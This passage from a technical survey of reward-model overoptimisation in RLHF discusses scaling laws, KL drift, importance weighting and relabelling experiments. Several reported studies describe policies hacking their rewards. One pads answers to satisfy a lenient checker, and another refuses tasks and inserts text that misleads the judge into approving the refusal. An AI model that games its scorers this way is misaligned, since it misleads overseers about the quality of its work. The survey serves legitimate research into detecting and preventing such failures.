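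They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured drift as

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. Two formulas fitted the gold reward $R$:

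$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is no longer the coefficient of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n, with value $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning, with value $\beta d$.

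As an illustration, take $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL | Gold reward, best-of-n | Answers needed per prompt | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 150 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 22,000 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 24 million | 0.89 |
| 20 | – | – | 0.90 (peak) |
| 50 | – | – | 0.77 |
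| 100 | – | – | 0.39 |
| 148 | – | – | 0.00 |

A developer is unlikely to lose the whole gain with best-of-n, because each further increase in KL requires sampling many more answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and under its formula the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the constants. The experiments fit the same general pattern, with reinforcement learning needing more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it, and reaching a higher peak.

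The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but that formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

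Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, choosing answers with higher proxy scores always raises the average gold reward, but by less than it raises the average proxy score. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of the $\beta$ term, to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. The starting policy can already produce such outputs. In best-of-n, every answer comes from that unchanged policy, and selecting by proxy score makes its rare, overrated answers common.

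### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak in true reward from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.55. Because the peak is so sensitive to $\beta$, a small error in fitting the curve could badly misplace the predicted stopping point.

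More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs gave no better gold scores than training for one, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave substantially better scores. The policy's size mattered less, though the comparison included only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

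Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the standard KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping the run early. At the same KL, penalised runs reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold reward. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

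Stopping early can still be valuable. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best KL penalty prevented the large loss of true reward that occurred without one. Both findings can hold if the penalty keeps a policy from passing the peak but doesn't raise the peak. A developer without a gold reward then has to guess how strong to make the penalty, which is as hard as guessing when to stop.

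### Learning directly from preferences

Direct preference optimisation trains on a fixed set of comparisons and has no separate reward model to freeze. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

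For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL grew. Models with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, and the largest held up better, especially with IPO. The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right.

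Unlike in the gold-reward design, people labelled the training pairs in this experiment and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the fall could come from disagreement between the labellers and GPT-4. Length was one visible shortcut, and the weaker models relied on it most, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

### Larger scorers and reasoning judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of data can support. They repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also simulated the ideal KL-penalised policy by reweighting the reference policy's answers, without training a policy.

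In a simplified model where answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p=1$, the limit from the data is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 raises this limit by only 37%, and it raises the largest useful KL budget from about 7 to about 13. Beyond that budget, further drift can't raise the limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

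The measured peaks also rose slowly. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a line in $M$ only 57.1%. This is strong evidence for diminishing returns, but the first two fits are too close to give more than weak evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. The gains may reflect wider coverage of prompts as much as the larger number of comparisons.

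Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. The proxy judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their proxy judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

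A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score fell similarly each time. A penalty above 0.1 might have stopped the policy sooner.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. A score of 100 means perfect agreement:

| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
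|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In the last two rows, the proxy and gold rewards both rose while the answers became useless. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the task and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judges used to train these policies were themselves trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they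 may have learned its weaknesses too. A gold-reward experiment can't reveal an error that the proxy and the gold scorer share.

### Experiments with an exact true reward

Tasks with an exact checker avoid this problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies for 150 steps against deliberately weakened checkers and scored every output with the exact checker. A policy trained against one lenient checker learned to pad its answers. Its final proxy score on held-out problems was 0.940, but its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

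A second checker gave full marks to any answer containing the right decision word. Soon every answer contained it, so all the scores were equal and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Although this proxy was badly wrong, it gave the policy almost nothing to exploit, and the true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began.

A wrong reward can still improve the policy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a run in which a 1-billion-parameter model learned school maths problems from a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The model used the right format 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose about a third as much as it did with an exact checker, which raised it from 18% to 44%. If a checker instead flips 10% of its right-or-wrong marks at random, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size.

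The true reward often falls during optimisation, but not inevitably. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no harm, because optimisation depends only on differences between scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that other kinds of error can make the true reward fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### KL divergence as a measure of staleness

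KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted, not how wrong the reward model is, and the two are most closely related within a single optimisation method. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning and found that KL predicted the gold reward well within each method. However, the same KL corresponded to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, so they advise against using it to compare them. The relation between proxy and gold scores was more alike across the methods, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores.

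*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that it also matters which part of the quality range a reward model misjudges. If the proxy reverses the order of the best answers, the policy can look fine at a small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows. If the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the policy comes close to the best possible win rate at a moderate KL. The optimal policy's KL is the same for each pattern of errors, so a developer watching only KL couldn't distinguish these cases. Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors at a tiny KL, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works with flawed reward models.

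Some reports of failure at a tiny KL may reflect KL logged per token rather than per answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.0073. If those figures covered whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would allow accuracy to change by at most about 8 percentage points between the two checkpoints. The small sample could account for the larger drop, as could measuring KL on the training questions, but the likelier explanation is that the logged KL is an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, 0.0073 per token adds up to about 2.2, which is no longer tiny. A KL limit copied from one training recipe to another can be wrong by a factor of hundreds if KL is measured per token in one and per answer in the other.

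## Experiments that reweight old data to match the current policy

KL divergence measures drift but doesn't make old data fit the new policy. Importance weighting, one of the corrections for stale samples, tries to do that. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the current policy, the answer's *importance weight* is

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} .$$

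For any quantity $f$, the average of $w(y)f(y)$ over the old policy's answers has the same expected value as the average of $f(y)$ over the current policy's answers, as long as the old policy had some chance of writing every answer the current one can write.

Suppose a trainer has stored 100 solutions to the farm problem, 50 that open with a guess and 50 that open with equations. The current model opens with a guess only 10% of the time but otherwise writes as before. Each guessing solution gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each equation solution gets 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The batch then counts as 10 guessing solutions and 90 equation solutions, which matches the current model's mix.

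### Reweighting the update or the reward model

A trainer can put the weight in either of two places. In the policy update, it multiplies the score of each old answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w(y)\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

With exact weights and enough data, reweighting old answers gives the same update as fresh answers would, so it corrects for stale samples. But it doesn't change the reward $r_\phi(x,y)$. If the reward model gives 0.9 to a padded solution that deserves 0.2, correctly weighted old answers push the policy towards padding as strongly as fresh ones would.

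To repair the reward, the weights have to enter the loss that fits the reward model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Each comparison needs two weights because it contains two answers. The old labels remain valid, since a person's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. Reweighting changes only the mix of comparisons, which can help when the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere.

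### Why exact weights fail on long answers

The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum over tokens, and its variance grows with the length of the answer. When the weights vary widely, a few answers dominate every average. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. For the farm batch, it is 61 out of 100.

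If the log weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the effective share of a large sample is $e^{-s^2}$. The last column below assumes that each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Standard deviation of log weights | Effective share of the data | Answer length that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 25 tokens |
| 1 | 37% | 100 tokens |
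| 2 | 1.8% | 400 tokens |
| 3 | 0.01% | 900 tokens |

When the log weights have a standard deviation of 3, an average over 100,000 stored answers is about as noisy as one over 12 fresh answers. The loss is greater for comparisons, because each pair combines the weights of two answers. If the two log weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3, the variance doubles and the effective share falls to about 1.5 in 100 million.

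In this normal case the effective share also equals $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a standard deviation of 3 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 4.5. More generally, the share is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the same divergence that bounds the error of a frozen reward model. Drift that can make the reward model unreliable therefore also reduces the effective amount of old data available to correct it.

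Trainers therefore limit the weights and accept some bias. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of an open training library, describes the main options. A trainer can cap each token's ratio separately, typically at 1.5 to 5, which reduces noise but can introduce bias that grows with the square of the answer's length. A trainer can also multiply the ratios first and cap the product, typically at 2 to 10, which follows the exact weight more closely but is noisier.

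Capping the product also treats long answers differently from short ones. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, a 100-token answer has a weight of 2.7 before capping, and a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 21,000. To avoid this, a trainer can compute the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in both cases, and discard answers whose mean is too far from 1. Li recommends discarding over capping when the most heavily weighted answers are likely to be garbage, since capped answers still affect training.

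### Clipping and the correction that PPO omits

PPO clips the ratio between the updated policy and the policy at the start of the update. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping discourages large policy changes on one batch, but it doesn't correct for the fact that the old policy visited the states in that batch.

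Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, tests the effect of restoring the missing correction. A language model can reach a partial answer only by writing its exact tokens, so the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching it is the product of the token ratios so far. In the two-choice problem from the theory of stale values, this ratio is $p/0.5$ for the second choice after B. Multiplying the surrogate's second term, $0.5\,(q-0.2)$, by this ratio gives the true gain, $p\,(q-0.2)$.

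The full product brings back the variance problem, so Siboni raises it to a power $\alpha$ between 0 (ordinary PPO) and 1 (the exact correction). One test used a toy problem small enough to list every possible sequence. At a KL divergence of about 0.33, PPO's average update had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. The exact correction removed the bias, but its mean squared error was about ten times PPO's. With $\alpha=0.25$, the cosine similarity rose to 0.53 and the mean squared error fell by about a third.

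A partial correction also sped up learning in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a task in which the right ending depended on how the answer began. With $\alpha=0.1$, it beat PPO on all 16 random seeds, by an average of 6.7 percentage points early in training. The exact correction beat PPO by only 0.1 points. When the right ending no longer depended on the beginning, the partial correction's lead over PPO fell to 1.9 points, and it did better on only half the seeds.

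On factory scheduling problems at published settings, the policy hardly drifted within a batch, and applying the correction throughout training beat PPO in only 4 of 60 comparisons. The correction's benefit outweighed its noise when the trainer reused each batch 30 times during the first 50 iterations, especially on the harder problems. On the hardest version of a seven-machine problem, the corrected run finished with 96% of schedules on time, against 79% for PPO. Some of that gap comes from reusing the data more, since heavier reuse without the correction also finished above PPO.

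Even exact weights may not give the best update from a limited batch. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, trained a network to identify handwritten digits from right-or-wrong feedback, using guesses from a copy of the policy that was 1,000 updates old. Without correction, the error stayed at 90%, no better than chance. Exact importance weights reduced it to about 8% after 10,000 updates. A rule without importance weights reduced it to 2%.

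That rule multiplies each update by $\sigma(A\cdot s)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $s$ is the action's surprisal under the current policy, $-\ln\pi(a)$. For an action that the current policy would take 1% of the time, the factor is 0.91 if the advantage is +0.5 and 0.09 if it is −0.5. The rule therefore preserves most of the update from an unlikely success, which the policy can learn from, and removes most of the update from a failure that the policy has already learned to avoid. These are small controlled tests, and the digit experiment used the correct label to compute its baseline, which real training couldn't do.

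### Training on delayed answers without importance weights

Language-model trainers have also tried leaving the weights out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the adjusted reward

$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is the same for every answer to a prompt when $\pi$ is the best policy under the KL penalty. Their method, GGPO, samples a group of $m$ answers and reduces

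$$\beta\ln\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R(y_i)/\beta}\right)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R(y_i),$$

which is zero only when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. Take one correct and one wrong answer, with $\beta=0.5$ and a policy that hasn't yet moved. The loss is 0.22. It falls to zero once training has made the correct answer 7.4 times as likely, relative to the wrong one, as it was under the reference policy. This condition is the same whichever policy wrote the answers, so the trainer can test it on old ones. A*-PO has the same property but needs a stored value for each prompt, whereas GGPO only compares answers within a group.

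To test the effect of delay, Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates on maths problems and refreshed the copy that writes the answers every $N$ updates. The answers were therefore between 0 and $N-1$ updates old. AGRO is a similar method that reduces the variance of the adjusted rewards and also omits importance weights. These are average accuracies on five sets of maths problems, over three seeds:

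| Method | $N=8$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| GRPO with capped token weights | – | 40.7% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | about 40.9% |
| GGPO | 46.6% | 46.4% |

GGPO stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% at every delay tested. Importance weights recovered less than half of what GRPO lost. GGPO doesn't use these weights, but that alone doesn't explain its stability, because AGRO doesn't use them either and lost 4.2 points.

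GGPO also depends on refreshing its reference policy, which it replaced with the current policy every 160 updates. In a single run with a fixed reference, its accuracy at the shortest delay was 33.0%, well below GRPO's. Refreshing GRPO's reference made almost no difference.

In a harder test, GGPO trained on one fixed set of answers. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 33% to 60% in 240 updates, then began to fall. By update 160, the effective share under exact importance weights was below 0.1%, so GGPO could learn from data that exact weighting would have made almost useless. Its theoretical guarantees still depend on how far the two policies differ. The simplest guarantee multiplies the loss by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any answer.

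Sakhi and colleagues offer a reason why training on uncorrected old answers can work. They study the squared loss that A*-PO and OAPL use, and ask which policy it leads to when the answers come from an older policy. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which training should multiply the old probability of an answer, and $A$ the answer's advantage. The solution satisfies

$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta},$$

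where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the new probabilities sum to one. If $\tau$ is zero, the factor is $e^{A/\beta}$, the usual exponential rule. If $\tau$ is positive, large advantages have much less effect. With $A/\beta=10$, the exponential rule makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely, but at $\tau=1$ the factor is only 7.9. This caution is useful when the trainer has only a few old answers to a prompt, because the exponential rule could put nearly all the probability on one of them.

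The target is aggressive rather than cautious when the stored value exceeds $V^*$, because $\tau$ is then negative. Sakhi and colleagues prove that $\tau$ is at least 1 if the average advantage is at least $\beta$, and their own version meets this condition. Their experiments compare two methods that both omit importance weights, so the results don't show whether omitting the weights works better than using them.

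In these maths experiments, a program checked the answers. With a frozen reward model, the same methods would still follow the model's errors.

### Reweighting the comparisons behind a reward model

The method that Ackermann and colleagues built on the weighted reward-model loss, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), works in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to labelled pairs of answers from the reference policy, with every weight equal to 1, and train the policy on it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
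2. Compute how likely the current policy is to write each answer in the old pairs, and refit the reward model on the same pairs with the new weights.
3. Make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset the value network and the optimiser, and train for another 100,000 samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if another stage is wanted.

The method needs no new labels, but it needs the reference policy's probability for every labelled answer, so a developer who bought or downloaded comparisons between answers from unknown models can't use it.

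An error bound describes how well the weighted fit should work. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that it finds from $N$ comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters for the current policy's answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*)\ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight and $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is, and it normally shrinks as $N$ grows. With unlimited comparisons and bounded weights, the weighted fit therefore reaches the best reward model for the current policy.

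For a real dataset, whether the bound is informative depends on $W$. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the main experiments, rewards between −1 and 1, and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about $0.011W$. Once $W$ exceeds 63, this term alone is larger than 0.69, the loss from guessing every comparison at random. Two answers of 106 tokens each reach a joint weight of 67 if the current policy makes each token 2% more likely.

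Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and on a shortened set of chatbot prompts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters was used both to label the data and to evaluate the results. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which this reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the one in the dataset. WPO and RLP also adapt to the new policy without human labels.

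| Task and model | PPO | DPO | WPO | RLP | OCRM, 2 stages | OCRM, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 64.5 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | 71.5 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
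| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM. Each other row comes from one seed, and the 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO instead of PPO. On TL;DR, PPO and three-stage OCRM trained on the same number of samples. Refitting the reward model twice increased the total runtime from 549 to 653 minutes.

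OCRM beat PPO in every row, by between 3 and 28 points at three stages. It also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, 70.4% against 57.0%. The full method clearly improved on this version of PPO.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The language-model experiments didn't use the exact weights. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced each pair's weight $w$ with

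$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, but even a pair that the current policy is $e^{50}$ times less likely to generate gets a weight of 0.95. If the original log weights had a standard deviation of 30, raising the weights to the power 0.001 would still leave an effective share of about 99.9%.

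The paper describes its exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. For an answer of 106 tokens, the geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009, nine times the one the paper uses. Because the weights are nearly equal, the refitted reward model has almost the same target as the original one. The theorem's argument for the weighted fit therefore doesn't explain the improvement in these runs.

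OCRM changes more than the weights between stages, and an ablation on TL;DR with Pythia 1B and a single seed separates some of these changes:

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, 2 stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, 3 stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

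Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model added 7.9 points. That is 88% of the gain from two-stage OCRM and 65% of the gain from three-stage OCRM. This change also appears in long reasoning runs, where it is called a reference reset. Moving the reference seems to do more than weaken the KL penalty, because PPO with a fixed reference scored below OCRM even at the best penalty strength that Ackermann and colleagues tried.

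The remaining 1.1 or 4.2 points reflect the combined effect of everything else in OCRM, including refitting the reward model, which could help even with equal weights. A second fit makes somewhat different accidental errors, so an answer that exploits the first reward model's errors may not score highly under the second. No control run refits the reward model at each stage with every weight set to 1.

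A test of different exponents doesn't show a benefit from stronger weighting either. With two stages, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. The four rates vary by 4.3 points with no trend, about as much as the largest remainder in the ablation. If the weights caused much of the gain, we would expect a thirtyfold larger exponent to make a consistent difference.

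Reweighting may therefore account for perhaps 1 to 4 of the 9 to 12 points in the ablation, and possibly none. The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights in that problem, and the policy got close to the optimum after three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. The problem fits the theory well because the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere and the weights don't have to cover hundreds of tokens.

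### Other ways to adapt without new human labels

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). It multiplies the loss on each comparison by the current policy's probabilities for the two answers. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this omits the denominator of the importance weight, which is the reference policy's probability. Suppose the current policy gives two answers a probability of 0.2 each, but the reference policy gave one 0.4 and the other 0.05. Their correct weights are 0.5 and 4, but WPO weights them equally. WPO's importance weighting is correct only if the reference policy was equally likely to write every answer. In the OCRM experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of the six settings and worse in three.

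Reward learning on policy (RLP) refits the reward model on the current policy's own answers, which avoids the variance problem, but it has to make up the labels. In the version Ackermann and colleagues tested, the policy wrote ten answers to each prompt, and another model grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If the largest group had at least four answers, the trainer labelled one of them as better than an answer from outside the group.

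These labels reward agreement among the policy's answers. That may help if the policy is usually right and its mistakes differ, but a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model may repeat the same bad answer. The largest group would then contain the exploit, and refitting would reinforce it. RLP scored below PPO in three of the four settings where both ran, and its win rate on the first had a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for RLP and wrote their own version, so the original might do better.

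*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input. These internal activations change as the policy trains, so the reward model can respond to the drift during the run. Hidden states may show that the policy now produces an answer for different reasons, but they contain no new judgments about whether people would prefer it.

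Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled text from the new setting. Their method, DIAL, trains one part of the network to distinguish labelled old examples from unlabelled new ones by their internal representations. The language model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable while a reward head learns people's preferences on the old set. If the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between examples, they prove that

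$$\text{error on new text}\ \le\ \text{error on old text}+\frac K2\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one set of examples has to move to match the other.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the reward model was transferred from tidy text to ordinary internet posts. Each test used a fixed pair of domains. A trainer could treat the reference policy's answers as the old domain and the current policy's as the new one, but Wu and Choudhury didn't test this use or train a policy against the resulting rewards.

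Making old and new answers look alike can also carry over a preference that no longer applies. In the earlier length example, a reward model that can't tell answers below 300 words from longer ones will get one of the two ranges wrong. In the hardest of the four tests, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on short fragments of arguments and tested them on full student essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, about the same as two simpler methods. Real labels helped much more, with a reward model trained on labelled essays reaching 0.86.

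## Experiments that collect new labels and retrain the reward model

Reweighting can't tell a reward model what people think of answers that no one has judged. Relabelling can, because it collects judgments on what the policy writes now. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the latest policy.
2. Ask people, or a trusted scorer, which answer in each pair is better.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or drop the old ones.
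4. Fit a new reward model.
5. Train the policy on it, and return to step 1.

The first pass is ordinary RLHF. Later passes give the reward model examples of the answers that its predecessor's errors encouraged.

### Four rounds with a known true reward

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model training and policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models trained on the gold model's labels had 70 million. Each round used 1,000 instructions with two answers apiece, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. Every configuration was run with eight random seeds except one, which had four.

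The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so it reduced the reward by only 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 200. These runs therefore show the effect of relabelling with almost no other constraint on the policy.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL in every run that restarted from the original policy, whichever comparisons the reward model used. Even reward models fitted to only the newest 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse. The fourth-round model of this kind had no more labels than the first-round model, and the policy started from the same place, so the improvement must come mainly from which policy wrote the labelled answers. This is the study's best evidence that fresh labels help even when the number of labels stays the same, although it comes from the configuration with only four seeds.

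Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Option | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest 1,000 only | No collapse at high KL |
| Comparisons | Equal samples from all rounds, 1,000 in total | Slightly better than newest only |
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Highest gold score, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |
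| Reward model | Newest only | As good as the combinations below at 70 million parameters |
| Reward model | Average or minimum of all rounds' scores | Close to pooled data, but only at 160 million parameters |
| Reward model | One model with averaged parameters | Similar to newest only |
| Starting policy | Original | Most reliable |
| Starting policy | Part of the way from the last round's start to its end | Improves each round but doesn't catch up |
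| Starting policy | Latest | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

### Why pooling wins and gains shrink

Pooling labels across rounds gives the reward model more data and wider coverage. A policy that restarts from the original model produces ordinary answers early in training and strange ones later. The pooled labels cover both, while labels for only the latest policy's answers cover few of the ordinary ones.

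The amount of data seems to matter more, though. Equal sampling also covers every round, but it keeps the total at 1,000 comparisons, and it did only slightly better than using the newest ones. The full pool had 4,000 by the fourth round. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 could help a great deal whichever policy wrote the answers. Wolf and colleagues didn't fit a reward model to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, a control that would settle this.

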